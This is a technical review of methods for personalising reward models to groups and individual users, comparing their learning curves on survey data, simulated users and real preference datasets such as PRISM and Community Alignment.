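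A *persona* is a written description of the user, such as "prefers short answers and dislikes disclaimers". SynthesizeMe has a language model reason about why a user made their earlier choices and write a persona, which goes into the prompt of the model that judges new pairs. In an optional step, Singh and colleagues' model also writes a description of the user before it responds. They train this step by rewarding descriptions that resemble the true one. This is possible for synthetic users, whose descriptions they wrote in advance, but most real communities have no agreed description to compare with.

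A practical advantage of a persona is that members of the community can read it and object, but a fluent description can rest on very little evidence. Developers often generate several candidates and keep the best, which can also cause overfitting when there are few comparisons. Suppose a developer tests ten personas on ten of the group's comparisons, and none predicts better than chance. If their scores are independent, the best persona will still predict about 7.4 of the ten choices correctly on average. The developer should therefore choose the persona on one set of comparisons and measure its accuracy on another, although this leaves fewer comparisons for each purpose.

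### Choosing between them

A method designed to adapt may make almost no use of what it has learned about a group. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) tested several of the methods described here on picking one of 64 responses for each user. When they replaced each user's fitted weights or example comparisons with another user's, the quality of the picks changed by at most 0.0008 for every trained method, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures word overlap with what the user had actually written. The language model had already seen a profile of the user when it wrote the 64 responses, which left less for the selection to personalise than ordinary responses would. Even so, the swap is easy for any developer to copy.

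For a group with 10 to 50 comparisons, the best default is probably a small set of signed weights with a penalty on distance from the population's weights. This model gives the population baseline when there are no comparisons, it can represent dislikes, and the developer can estimate its error from the number of weights. GPO and VPL become more attractive when there are hundreds of earlier groups to learn from. Personas suit communities whose preferences are easy to put into words. In the table below, B is the number of base functions in *LoRe* and K is the number of prototypes in PAL.

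| Method | What it estimates for a new group | Unseen groups without retraining the shared part? | What happens as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | Thousands of weights or more | No, each group needs its own training | Overfits until n is in the thousands |
| Signed weights on shared features (Barreto and colleagues, Shenfeld and colleagues) | d weights, often between 6 and 32 | Yes | Approaches the best weights for the frozen features, with an excess log loss of about d/(2n) |
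| *LoRe* | B − 1 free weights | Yes | Approaches the best permitted mixture, which may exclude the group's real tastes |
| PAL (Chen and colleagues) | K − 1 free weights | Yes | Should approach the best mixture of prototypes, but barely moved in *LoRe*'s tests |
| Meta Reward Modeling (Cai and colleagues) | 2 weights | Yes | Stays near the shared start unless the developer allows more or larger steps |
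| GPO (Zhao and colleagues) | Nothing, the comparisons are an input | Yes | Can improve up to roughly the context sizes used in training |
| VPL (Poddar and colleagues) | Nothing fitted, the encoder computes z | Yes | Should become more certain of z, but keeps any errors in the encoder |
| Persona (SynthesizeMe) | A short text | Yes | Gives the persona more support, but a short text can hold only so much detail |
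| Few-shot preference optimization (Singh and colleagues) | Nothing fitted, with an optional description | Yes | Can improve until the prompt is full or longer than those used in training |

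## Learning curves for survey groups and simulated users

In published learning curves, the first ten or twenty examples often bring most of the improvement when those examples are survey results or come from simulated users. A developer can't use these numbers to estimate how many comparisons a real community would need to label, because one survey result summarises many people's answers, and simulated users are far more consistent than people.

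### Survey groups

In their 2023 experiments with GPO, Zhao and colleagues used 500 survey questions for the 22 American groups, such as Republicans, Hindus, college graduates and people with incomes below $30,000. They chose questions on which such groups often disagree. For the 14 countries, which included Nigeria, Japan and Brazil, they used 2,554 questions. In each experiment, they trained GPO on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested it on the rest. For each test group, GPO received the answers to 15 or 20 questions, depending on which language model converted the text into numbers, and predicted the group's answers to other questions.

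The metric is an *alignment score*, which is 1 minus the distance between the predicted and actual distributions of answers, averaged over the questions. The options in the American surveys mostly run along a scale, for example from "a great deal" to "not at all", so the researchers used the Wasserstein distance. This is the least movement along the scale that turns one distribution into the other, where moving 10% of people by one step counts as 0.1. Dividing this distance by the number of steps between the ends of the scale keeps the score between 0 and 1.

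Suppose a group splits 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four ordered options, and a model predicts 25% for each. Correcting the prediction means moving 15% of people across the first boundary between options, 20% across the second and 15% across the third, a total of 0.5. The scale has three steps, so the score is 1 − 0.5/3 = 0.83. A model with no information about the group can therefore score above 0.8. On a yes/no question, the score is 1 minus the gap between the predicted and actual shares.

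With representations from Alpaca-7B, one of the two language models, GPO scored 0.920 on American groups after training on 40% of them and 0.946 after training on 80%. Averaged over both language models and all three splits, it scored 7.1% higher than the next-best method, a language model fine-tuned to use the examples in its prompt. If GPO's average was about 0.93, the next-best method's was about 0.87. On a yes/no question, those scores would mean average errors of about 7 and 13 percentage points.

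Countries were harder to predict. Their questions often have options with no natural order, so the researchers scored predictions with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores order. GPO beat the next-best method by 8.4%, but its scores with Alpaca-7B were only 0.80 to 0.82. On a yes/no question, a prediction of 50/50 scores about 0.80 when a country splits 73/27 (with logarithms to base 2). Even the best method's predictions were therefore still far from countries' actual answers on many questions.

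Zhao and colleagues plotted the score against the number of examples for Nigeria. GPO's score improved with fewer than ten examples. Fine-tuning a separate model on Nigeria's answers raised the score more slowly. Putting the answers in a language model's prompt helped at first, but the gains then levelled off and varied more between runs. Both language models date from 2023, so the poor prompting results are weak evidence about current models.

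The Nigerian curve is good evidence that the examples themselves help, because a model that ignored them would have a flat curve. The average scores are harder to interpret because the experiments had no population baseline, which would predict a group's answers from the average of the other groups' answers. If groups typically differ from that average by 7 points on a yes/no question, this baseline would score 0.93. All groups answered the same surveys, so GPO had probably also seen other groups' answers to its test questions during training. It would not have that advantage for a community with its own topics.

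### What a survey example is worth in comparisons

National surveys commonly interview about 1,000 people per country, so ten of GPO's survey examples would summarize about 10,000 individual answers. An American subgroup would be smaller, but even with 100 respondents per question, ten examples would summarize 1,000 answers.

The difference in precision is just as large. The standard error of an evenly split share is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 respondents and 50 points with one. A developer who collects one comparison on each of ten pairs therefore has ten very noisy estimates, whereas the ten given to GPO were nearly exact.

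A developer could get most of the benefit with less precision than the survey's. Suppose groups' shares on a question vary with a standard deviation of 11 points, which gives k = 20 in the earlier formula for combining a group's answers with the population average. The group's answers then get 98% of the weight with 1,000 respondents, 90% with 180, and 50% with 20. Ten survey examples would correspond to roughly 1,800 comparisons at 90% weight, or 200 at 50%. These figures treat each question separately. If several questions reflect one underlying attitude, answers to one also help predict the others, so fewer comparisons would be needed.

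The rise in Nigeria's score with "fewer than ten examples" therefore probably reflects hundreds of comparisons, perhaps more than a thousand, so it doesn't show that ten comparisons are enough to predict a nation's preferences.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a test in which each example was one person's answer, which is closer to a comparison. They took 100 participants from each of 15 American surveys. Each survey covered a single topic, such as guns, and every participant had answered 30 questions. The models received 12 of a person's answers and predicted the other 18, and GPO was more accurate than the methods it was tested against across the 15 topics. But because the questions were all on one topic, the 12 answers helped a lot in predicting the rest. A person's comparisons of chatbot responses about cooking would be less useful for predicting their comparisons about tax. The test also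 lacked a baseline that always predicts the most popular answer.

Adding a description of the group to each example did not help GPO. With the largest set of training groups, the score on American groups fell from 0.946 to 0.926. The researchers suggest that GPO, unlike a language model, has no general knowledge with which to interpret the description.

### A full curve from simulated users

Barreto and colleagues measured the most detailed learning curve for comparisons, but their users were simulated. They took pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of chatbot answers, and computed 13 properties of each response. Some are superficial, such as length, the share of punctuation marks and how often neighbouring words alliterate. Others depend on grammar, such as the share of adverbs, or on meaning, such as the share of words that are synonyms of words in the prompt.

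Each simulated user either likes or dislikes each of 13 properties, all with equal strength, which allows 8,192 different users. In the main experiments, a user had a 70% chance of liking each property. To label a pair, the program adds up the properties the user likes in each response, subtracts those the user dislikes, and always picks the response with the higher total, so the labels contain no mistakes.

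The reward model learned 32 features from 60 simulated users, without access to the 13 properties. These users supplied about 192,000 labels in total, or 3,200 each. The researchers then fitted 32 weights for each of 500 unseen users. The population baseline predicted 62.6% of the unseen users' choices.

| Comparisons from the new user | Held-out accuracy | 99% margin | Difference from the baseline |
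|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% | ±2.2 points | −7.8 points |
| 3 | 57.5% | ±1.1 | −5.1 |
| 5 | 58.9% | ±0.6 | −3.7 |
| 10 | 70.5% | ±1.8 | +8.0 |
| 30 | 76.6% | ±7.9 | +14.0 |
| 50 | 77.7% | ±3.3 | +15.1 |
| 70 | 78.4% | ±2.2 | +15.8 |
| 90 | 79.0% | ±1.7 | +16.4 |

With five comparisons or fewer, the curve falls below the baseline, as described earlier, because the method fits each user's weights from scratch instead of starting from the population's.

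Barreto and colleagues note that many combinations of the 13 properties can fit a few choices, which explains the low scores up to 5 comparisons. But this doesn't explain why accuracy rises by 11.6 points between 5 and 10 comparisons, after rising by only 4 points between 1 and 5. The researchers added the results for 1, 3 and 5 comparisons later, to extend the original curve, so a difference between the runs may have contributed to the jump. Until someone repeats the experiment with 6, 7 and 8 comparisons, developers won't have enough evidence to treat 10 as a threshold.

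The range at 30 comparisons is also unusually wide, from 68.7% to 84.5%, and includes the results for 10 and 90 comparisons. Each figure averages only five runs, so one or two unusual runs could have caused the wide range. Even the lower end is above the baseline, which supports the paper's claim that 30 comparisons are enough to beat a generic model. But the range is too wide to show how much accuracy improves between 10 and 30 comparisons.

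These users never contradict themselves, so the highest possible accuracy is 100%. But the curve flattens just below 80%, and the last 40 comparisons add only 1.3 points. Most of the remaining errors probably come from the shared part, whose 32 learned features capture the 13 properties imperfectly. More comparisons from the new user would not improve those features.

Other ways of adapting did much worse with the same users. One method trains a small network together with the new users' weights, instead of freezing the features first. Two versions reached 55.4% and 52.4% with 10 comparisons per user, and 57.1% and 56.2% with 100, both still below the baseline. The choice of shared features mattered far more here than 90 extra comparisons per user.

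Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, the two language models mentioned earlier, did no better than chance with ten of a user's comparisons in the prompt. To find out why, the researchers simulated a simpler user who always prefers the more helpful response, as rated by GPT-4. Gemini predicted 63.4% of this user's choices with no examples and 62.0% with ten, while GPT-4o predicted 63.9% with ten. The models apparently made no use of the examples and applied their default standard for a good answer, which fit a user who values helpfulness but not one who dislikes adverbs.

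### Users with more natural tastes

Real users don't choose chatbot responses by their vowel and adverb counts, so Barreto and colleagues also used other reward models as simulated users. Eight public reward models labelled the UltraFeedback pairs. The researchers trained on the labels from seven, adapted to the eighth with 50 comparisons, and repeated this with each one held out. They did the same with PersonalLLM, a dataset in which ten reward models score every response. Their method matched or beat the population baseline in most cases, but the gains were less consistent than with the invented users.

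The choice of pairs also favoured adaptation. The reward models agreed on most pairs, so the researchers dropped every pair on which two or fewer disagreed with the majority. With eight users, this leaves pairs that split 5–3 or 4–4, so a model that gives everyone the same prediction can be right for at most five users in eight, or 62.5%. A community's ordinary prompts would include the pairs on which nearly everyone agrees, where adaptation can add nothing.

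Barreto and colleagues suggest that real people would benefit more, because each of these reward models averages out the differences between many people. But Eldagla and colleagues found that a real user's own weights predicted that user's choices no better than a stranger's weights did, which is evidence against this suggestion.

Accuracy was also modest when simulated users cared about qualities of a good answer. Barreto and colleagues compared their method with Variational Preference Learning on four such users, who each cared about only one of helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. With two to eight comparisons, their method averaged 61.6% accuracy, almost the same as the 61.5% that the other method's developers had reported. All four users had also taken part in training, which should have made them easier to predict than unseen users.

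### Personas written by a language model

Singh and colleagues used 1,500 personas, each with an age, a home region and a written description of tastes and habits. A language model labelled pairs of responses as each persona would. The researchers trained a small language model to answer questions using a few of a persona's comparisons, then tested it on new personas and new questions. They measured how often a language-model judge preferred its answers to those of the same model before this training. Unlike held-out accuracy, this *win rate* measures written answers, but 50% again means no improvement.

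The personalised model's win rate was 65.7% with one comparison, 69.3% with two, 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight. The gain from personalisation should be measured against the 72.4% win rate of a model trained with the same loss, apparently without any information about individual users, rather than against 50%. The personalised model was therefore only about level with general preference training at four comparisons, and about 10 points ahead at eight.

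With eight comparisons, a model that first wrote a description of the user reached a win rate of 90.3%, compared with 90.9% for a model given the persona's true description. Eight answers can distinguish at most 256 kinds of user, so they must have captured nearly everything that affected the judge's decisions, though real communities may be harder to summarise.

The way the researchers prepared the labels helps explain this. The first versions of the personas often included nothing about a question's topic, so the same persona might prefer a vegan recipe in one pair and a steakhouse in another. In those cases, they had a language model pick an answer at random and add a sentence to the persona justifying it. They then relabelled everything using the longer descriptions. They also discarded pairs whose label changed when they swapped the order of the two responses.

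These steps removed most of the inconsistency. Before the rewriting, the average entropy of a label was 0.64 nats, about the same as choosing one response 66% of the time. Afterwards it was 0.13 nats, equivalent to choosing it 97% of the time. Singh and colleagues had a good reason to do this, because a method that learns from many users needs a consistent pattern in their answers. But the original personas were probably closer to real people in how consistently they answered.

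The researchers then tested the model on 50 people, who labelled some pairs and judged answers to 11 new questions. They preferred the personalised answers to the original model's 68.2% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned on varied viewpoints 72.3% of the time. Neither of those models had the general preference training, which was enough to win 72.4% of the simulated contests without any personal information, so the study can't show how much people's own comparisons contributed to these results.

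### When adaptation reverses the population's preferences

In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) directly tested how much the choice of simulated user matters. They used *mixture-of-experts* reward models, which contain several small scoring functions, called experts, and a router that weights each expert for a given prompt. To adapt to a user, they adjusted only the router and kept the experts fixed.

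In two of the three versions of the design compared, an ordinary one and one called MiCRo, the experts behaved almost identically to one another. In the third, called sparse, the training loss rewarded the router for relying on few experts per prompt and penalised experts whose score gaps were correlated. This made the experts more distinct, so adjusting the router could change the predictions more.

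The main test used a dataset of *preference reversals*, where the better of two responses depends on which quality the user cares about. After 50 comparisons, the sparse version had gained 25.8 points on average and reached 72.1%, while the ordinary version had gained 9.6 points and reached 53.5%. The sparse version made more than half of its gain, 14 points, in the first five comparisons.

| What the simulated user values | Sparse version before adaptation | After 50 comparisons |
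|---|---|---|
| Creativity and originality | 29.2% | 60.2% |
| Humour and entertainment | 29.8% | 80.6% |
| Linguistic creativity | 30.8% | 74.0% |
| Narrative and storytelling | 40.0% | 68.8% |
| User friendliness | 40.5% | 55.1% |
| Scientific rigour | 75.0% | 82.5% |
| Factual accuracy | 78.9% | 83.6% |

For five of the seven users, the unadapted model starts below 50% accuracy, which is worse than chance. Reversing every prediction would turn an accuracy of 30% into 70%. Doing this for those five users and leaving the other two alone would give an average of 69.1%, only 3 points below what the sparse version achieved with 50 comparisons. Most of the gain could therefore come from learning only whether each user disagrees with the population. A handful of comparisons is often enough for that, as in the earlier example of telling direct communities from cautious ones.

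The same 50 comparisons added only 7.5 points for scientific rigour and 4.7 for factual accuracy, where the population's preferences already fitted the user fairly well. These two results are a better guide to the gain to expect for a community whose preferences mostly match the population's.

The training data for the shared part also mattered. When Wang and colleagues trained the experts on public votes between chatbots on LMArena, the ordinary version reached 78.7% after adaptation and the sparse version 79.2%. A simpler method that reweights 20 complete reward models reached 80.0%. Changing the training data raised the ordinary version's result by 25 points without more comparisons from the user, and almost eliminated the sparse version's advantage.

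On PersonalLLM, where the preferences come from ordinary reward models, the sparse version gained 2.5 points, about a tenth of its gain on the reversal data. The ordinary version lost 0.7 points and MiCRo lost 0.9, so users of those two models would have been slightly better off without adaptation. Testing a method only on preference reversals would therefore greatly overstate its benefit for more typical users.

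### Why a few comparisons go so far in simulation

Information theory gives a lower limit on the number of comparisons needed. Each of the 13 signs that define a user in Barreto and colleagues' main experiment is a plus with probability 70%, so specifying one sign takes about 0.88 bits and specifying all 13 takes about 11.5. An error-free answer supplies at most one bit, so about 12 comparisons could identify the user exactly if the pairs were ideal. Accuracy well above the baseline after ten comparisons is therefore unsurprising.

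People supply less information per answer. In the retest described earlier, participants repeated their choice 68% of the time. If they were equally consistent on every pair, they went against their usual preference 20% of the time. An answer with that much noise carries at most 0.28 bits, so identifying the same user would take at least 41 comparisons. In a group that splits 70/30 on every pair, each member's answer carries at most 0.12 bits about the majority's preference, and the minimum rises to 97. Choosing pairs at random would increase the number of comparisons needed in every case.

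Noise in the test answers also makes the benefit look smaller. If a fraction f of those answers go against the usual preference, any difference in accuracy between two models is multiplied by 1 − 2f. Even if the noise did not change the fitted weights, the 16.4-point advantage after 90 comparisons would shrink to 9.9 points with f = 20% and 6.6 points with f = 30%, and detecting it would take a larger test set.

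The simulated users were also simple. The same 13 properties determined the choices of the 60 training users and the new users, and every user had a 70% chance of liking each property. The shared part could therefore learn everything a new user might care about. But frozen features may miss something that matters to a real community.

Adapting to each user can raise accuracy by an unusually large amount here because the users disagree strongly. Two users take opposite sides on a given property 42% of the time, and no property makes a response better for everyone. If the properties vary independently and by similar amounts, a model that perfectly captures the population's average tastes will predict a user's choice correctly on about 63% of pairs. The baseline scored 62.6%, so it had probably learned almost everything the users had in common. The remaining 37 points depended on individual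 taste, and all of them were predictable because the users' answers had no noise.

There is much less room for improvement with real users. Cai and colleagues' baseline correctly predicted 64.2% of unseen PRISM users' choices, and the ceiling for a single user in the retest was 68% to 80%. These figures come from different datasets, but they suggest that perfect adaptation might raise accuracy by 4 to 16 percentage points.

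Barreto and colleagues varied how much users' preferences opposed each other. As they made the users more alike, the baseline improved while the adapted model's accuracy hardly changed, so the advantage of adapting shrank. The number of comparisons needed for a given gain therefore depends on how much opposition the experimenter chose to assume.

A developer can still use simulation to plan how many comparisons to collect by making the simulated users harder to predict. For example, the developer can reverse 20% to 30% of their answers at random, give them many preferences in common, and include some tastes that no training user had. If the learning curve still rises well above the population baseline within the planned number of comparisons, the method is worth trying on the community. If it rises that far only when users are perfectly consistent and have opposite tastes, the planned number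 is probably too small.

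## Learning curves for real people's comparisons

On real people's comparisons, the best-supported gains over a population baseline are about one percentage point, and one careful study found none. In 2025, *LoRe* reported a ten-point gain, but a bug in its data-preparation code appears to have affected its figures.

### Three datasets

PRISM contains comparisons from many people, but only a few from each. Kirk and colleagues had each participant write an opening prompt and rate the answers of up to four chatbots on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The chatbot with the highest rating continued the conversation, and at each later turn the participant rated two of its answers.

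Researchers turn these ratings into comparisons, so four rated answers give six pairs. These pairs provide less information than six independent comparisons, because someone who rates A above B and B above C has automatically placed A above C. Ranking four answers provides at most 4.6 bits, while six independent comparisons could provide 6. People may also disagree little about these pairs, since many contain two answers from the same chatbot and all the chatbots were told to stay under 50 words.

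PRISM suits tests on unseen users because researchers can set aside hundreds of its participants. But most participants had only five or six conversations, so a learning curve ends after few examples. The amount of data per user also differs between papers. *LoRe* counts 3.9 examples per unseen user, while Eldagla and colleagues had a median of 15 pairs per user in their test set alone.

In the Reddit TLDR dataset, workers read a Reddit post and chose the better of two summaries. Cai and colleagues kept the 40 workers with at least 50 judgements, who averaged about 3,750 each. With that many, a learning curve for one person could run past 1,000 comparisons and leave enough test pairs to measure that person's accuracy to within about two percentage points. However, 40 workers are too few to show much about how widely people in general differ, and choosing the better summary probably involves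 less personal taste than choosing an answer about religion.

Community Alignment lies between the two. Zhang and colleagues hired 3,603 annotators in five countries through a data-labelling platform, and none completed more than 249 conversations. The instructions told annotators to rely only on their own opinions. Annotators judged answers to prewritten prompts before writing their own prompts, so the dataset has several judgements of some pairs. Some annotators made enough comparisons for a learning curve that extends beyond 50 comparisons.

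### A gain of about one point

Cai and colleagues randomly split the users into a training half and an unseen half 20 times. On PRISM, they used half of each unseen user's data for adaptation and the rest for testing. On Reddit TLDR, they used 100 or 150 comparisons from each of the 20 training users, and 50 from each unseen user for adaptation.

| Accuracy on unseen users | PRISM | Reddit TLDR, 100 per training user | Reddit TLDR, 150 per training user |
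|---|---|---|---|
| Population baseline | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| GPO | 64.2% | 68.0% | 68.6% |
| Variational Preference Learning | 64.0% | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| PAL | 61.4% | 65.9% | 66.7% |
| *LoRe* | 63.1% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, older embeddings | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer embeddings | 65.2% | 69.6% | 69.8% |

On PRISM, none of the four older methods beats the baseline. Meta Reward Modeling, which Cai and colleagues propose, beats it by 1.0 point in the bottom row. That gain overstates the method's benefit, because the bottom row uses embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent responses) from a newer pretrained reward model, while most of the other methods use an older one. With the older embeddings, the gain is 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 or 1.3 on Reddit TLDR.

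Averaging the results over 20 splits removes much of the random variation between splits. But every split reuses the same participants, so the average can't show whether other people would benefit equally. This is a bigger problem for Reddit TLDR than for PRISM, because Reddit TLDR has only 40 workers.

In the Reddit results, raising each training user's contribution from 100 to 150 comparisons adds 1,000 comparisons to the shared part and improves the baseline by 0.4 points. The 20 unseen users' adaptation comparisons also total 1,000, and with them Meta Reward Modeling scores 1.2 points above the baseline. If adaptation accounts for the whole 1.2 points, comparisons from the users themselves would raise the score roughly three times as much as the same number from other people.

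Adaptation may not account for all of the 0.7-point gain on PRISM, because the method also trains its shared part differently. When Cai and colleagues removed the meta-learning and fitted each user's weights independently, accuracy fell to 63.1%, below the baseline. This shows that the learned starting weights matter, but not how much the new user's comparisons add to them. Measuring that would require a score for the trained model before adaptation, which the results table doesn't include. Adaptation may change the weights by only about 0.001, as calculated earlier, so some of the gain could come from starting weights that suit everyone better.

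Cai and colleagues also varied the number of examples from each unseen user. They describe accuracy rising steadily for all methods, with their own ahead throughout and *LoRe* improving noticeably only with more examples. The rise suggests that the examples help, but it does not mean that the older methods ever overtook the baseline. GPO ends level with the baseline on PRISM, so if its accuracy rose steadily to that point, it was below the baseline with fewer examples.

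### The ten-point gain and its correction

The *LoRe* paper used the same two datasets and reported much larger gains for its method than Cai and colleagues found when they later ran it.

| Unseen users | Published baseline | Published *LoRe* | Published gain | Gain in the run by Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 61.0% | 71.0% | +10.0 points | −1.1 points |
| Reddit TLDR, 100 per training user | 60.0% | 66.2% | +6.2 | +0.8 |
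| Reddit TLDR, 150 per training user | 64.3% | 66.7% | +2.4 | +0.6 |

The paper's learning curves average results over 20 random draws of examples at each budget. Its method improves steadily as users supply more examples, and faster than the two personalised methods it is compared with. On PRISM, the ten-point gain comes from fewer than four examples per person. That would be surprising even for simulated users who never contradict themselves, and results for Barreto and colleagues' simulated users were still below the baseline at five examples.

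Eldagla and colleagues found two faults in the public *LoRe* code. One was that the code stored each chosen response as ordinary text but each rejected response as a Python list, so the rejected text reached the model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. A model could identify the rejected response by its brackets, even in the test pairs, without learning anything about preferences. After Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, level with the off-the-shelf reward model.

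The other fault was that, for that off-the-shelf model, the code used a column of numbers from an internal layer instead of the part that turns an embedding into a score. This may explain why *LoRe* reports 57.3% for the model on unseen Reddit users, while Cai and colleagues report 62.6% for what seems to be the same model.

Eldagla and colleagues report that private correspondence with the *LoRe* researchers indicates that the formatting fault affected the published accuracies. They don't specify which tables, and the fault doesn't fully explain the PRISM result. A model that exploited the brackets completely would score about 98%, not 71%. The published population baseline used the same kind of embeddings and should have been able to exploit the brackets too, yet it scored only 61%. The independent run of the method is still a better guide for planning than the published gain.

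### Sixty unseen users

Eldagla and colleagues then tested adaptation with their own method, Reward Basis Decomposition, which gives each user a population term plus a personal deviation. They selected 200 people from Community Alignment who wrote in English and had at least 50 usable pairs. They fitted the shared features and the population term using 140 of these people, then froze both and fitted only the deviation for each of the other 60.

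| Comparisons from the new user | Off-the-shelf model | Population baseline | Adapted model | Adapted minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 points |
| 10 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The adapted model never beats the baseline. The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations each way. At five comparisons, that interval runs from a loss of 4.4 points to a gain of 2.0, so the measured loss could be chance. At 50, it runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 0.3. A developer could therefore be fairly confident that 50 comparisons would not produce a two-point gain with this method and similar users, although three runs may understate how much results vary between people.

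The penalty on the deviations may have contributed to the loss at small n. In Eldagla and colleagues' training formula, the loss function averages over comparisons, and the penalty has a fixed strength. If they adapted to new users in the same way, a user's answers would have the same weight relative to the population term at five comparisons as at 50. The formula derived earlier gives a new group's answers a weight of n/(n + k), so five answers should have much less influence than 50. A penalty that weakened as n grew might have avoided the loss at small n, but this alone gives no reason to expect a gain at 50.

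The population term beat the off-the-shelf model by 2.9 points on people who had supplied no comparisons. Comparisons from 140 other people on similar material therefore helped to predict these users' choices, but adding 50 of the users' own comparisons did not measurably improve the predictions.

Personal deviations didn't improve accuracy, even for users with more comparisons. Among the 200 users, who had a median of 225 pairs each, setting every personal deviation to zero after fitting changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Eldagla and colleagues found no gain among the 141 users with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250. They reserved 40% of conversation turns for validation and testing, which still left a user with 200 pairs roughly 120 for fitting. The deviations also contributed nothing at any penalty strength they tried, from zero to well above the chosen value.

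Giving the model more freedom to fit the training choices made its predictions of new choices worse. On the same data, the corrected *LoRe* code predicted 99.5% of the choices it was fitted to but only 61% of new ones, about three points below the off-the-shelf model. Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 72.5% of the choices it was fitted to and 67% of new ones.

### What the planted signal rules out

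To check whether the method could miss real differences between people, Eldagla and colleagues built a synthetic dataset in which users disagreed about 37% of the response pairs. A single scoring direction for everyone predicted 52% of choices, while each user's own direction predicted 91%. The test also confirmed that a method needs negative weights or a second shared direction to represent opposite tastes. With one shared direction, Reward Basis Decomposition scored 89.0% and *LoRe* scored 50.9%, but *LoRe* reached 88.8% with two.

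They then planted a preference in PRISM itself. They chose a direction in the embeddings, removed any preference the real choices showed along it, and added one that pointed one way for one group of users and the opposite way for another. Accuracy rose from 54% without the planted preference to 83% with it. Each user's own direction predicted 88% of choices, compared with 57% for a single direction for all users. With only 15 pairs per user, the method assigned about 99% of users to the correct group.

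PRISM therefore has enough comparisons per person to reveal a preference of this strength, but the planted preference was very strong. It shifted each pair's embedding difference by half the typical length of such a difference. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically accounts for 1/64 of that length, so the shift was about 32 times larger than the ordinary variation along such a direction. The reported strengths are 0, 0.5 and 4 times the typical length, so they don't show the weakest preference the method can detect.

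Eldagla and colleagues say their result shows only what their method can recover from these data and embeddings, not that individual preferences don't exist. The method could have missed preferences that are weaker or that the embeddings represent differently. The study also covers only two real datasets and one reward model, and even in the synthetic data the method matched only about half the users to their own planted direction.

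### Positive results with real users

Language models that read a user's past choices have produced larger gains, though from weaker starting points. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* tests its written personas on 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous chatbots, and on 723 PRISM participants. The median user had seven pairs in the Chatbot Arena data and 22 in PRISM. With an 8-billion-parameter language model as the judge, the full method raised accuracy from 53.7% to 61.6% on Chatbot Arena and from 52.8% to 55.2% on PRISM. The margin on each figure was about four points for Chatbot Arena and about 1.2 points for PRISM.

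These judges had never been trained on other people's comparisons from the same datasets. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that an ordinary fine-tuned reward model of the same size, without personalisation, scored 67.2% on Chatbot Arena and 63.3% on PRISM, for what appear to be the same filtered users. The judge with personas scored 5.6 points below this population baseline on Chatbot Arena and 8 points below it on PRISM. As with the 60 unseen users, other people's choices were more useful than a few choices by the same person.

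SynthesizeMe reports its best results from adding personas to a fine-tuned reward model. When Cai and colleagues ran a fine-tuned version, it scored 64.5% on unseen PRISM users, 0.3 points above their baseline, but its accuracy varied by 1.1 points between splits. They tested it on only a quarter of each user's test pairs to save computation. On Reddit TLDR, it scored 0.2 points above the baseline in one setting and 0.2 points below in the other.

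Kirk and colleagues tested whether people notice the difference in conversation. The 530 participants who returned two years after PRISM talked with four models without knowing which was which. One was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on everyone's PRISM comparisons. Another had the same training plus a vector for each participant, learned from that person's own comparisons. Participants preferred these two models to the other two, which were the original model and one that received a description of the participant in its prompt. But the personal vectors gave only a marginal advantage over training on everyone's comparisons.

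These users' comparisons had already helped to train the shared part, which should have favoured personalisation, although some tastes may have changed over the two years. Kirk and colleagues also ran the whole experiment using a language model to simulate each participant. The simulation recovered the overall ranking of the models but predicted individual judgements much less accurately than people's own consistency would allow, which is another reason to distrust learning curves from simulated users.

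### Why the gains are so small

Cai and colleagues blame a shortage of data, since most personalised methods did relatively better on Reddit TLDR, where each user supplied more. A shortage probably explains why some methods fall below the baseline on PRISM, but it is a poor explanation for Community Alignment, where people with more than 200 pairs gained nothing. One possibility, which none of these studies tested, is that a worker who has judged thousands of summaries settles into a simple rule, such as preferring more detail, which a model can learn from 50 examples.

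Individual differences may simply be small on these pairs. They could still exist, because accuracy is a blunt measure of modest differences. Suppose the share of people who prefer the first response varies evenly from 18% to 82% across pairs. A perfect population baseline would then score 66%, close to the figure on Community Alignment. If each user's own probabilities differ from these shares by a standard deviation of τ, knowing them exactly would raise accuracy by about

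τ² / 0.64,

where 0.64 is the width of the range. With τ at 5 percentage points, perfect knowledge of the user adds only 0.4 points of accuracy. With τ at 11 it adds 1.9 points, and with τ at 15 it adds 3.5. The gain is small because, as explained earlier, accuracy changes only when the favoured response does, and that happens mostly on nearly even pairs. The results with 50 comparisons are therefore compatible with users who differ from the population by several points on every pair.

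The embeddings could also have lost the relevant information. Cai and colleagues, *LoRe*, and Eldagla and colleagues all use embeddings from reward models trained to score a response the same for everyone. Such training tends to leave out traits that some people like and others dislike equally. The planted signal can't rule this out, because the researchers added it to the embeddings after any such loss would have occurred. The main evidence against this explanation comes from Kirk and colleagues, who trained the language model itself together with the personal vectors and still found only a marginal gain.

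Personal tastes might instead be too complicated for a weighted sum of features, for example if they change with the prompt. GPO and Variational Preference Learning can represent more complicated patterns, but neither beats the baseline on PRISM. Cai and colleagues also replaced their weighted sum with a small neural network, and accuracy fell from 64.9% to 63.8%. Complicated tastes would take more comparisons to learn, though, so these failures with few comparisons don't rule them out.

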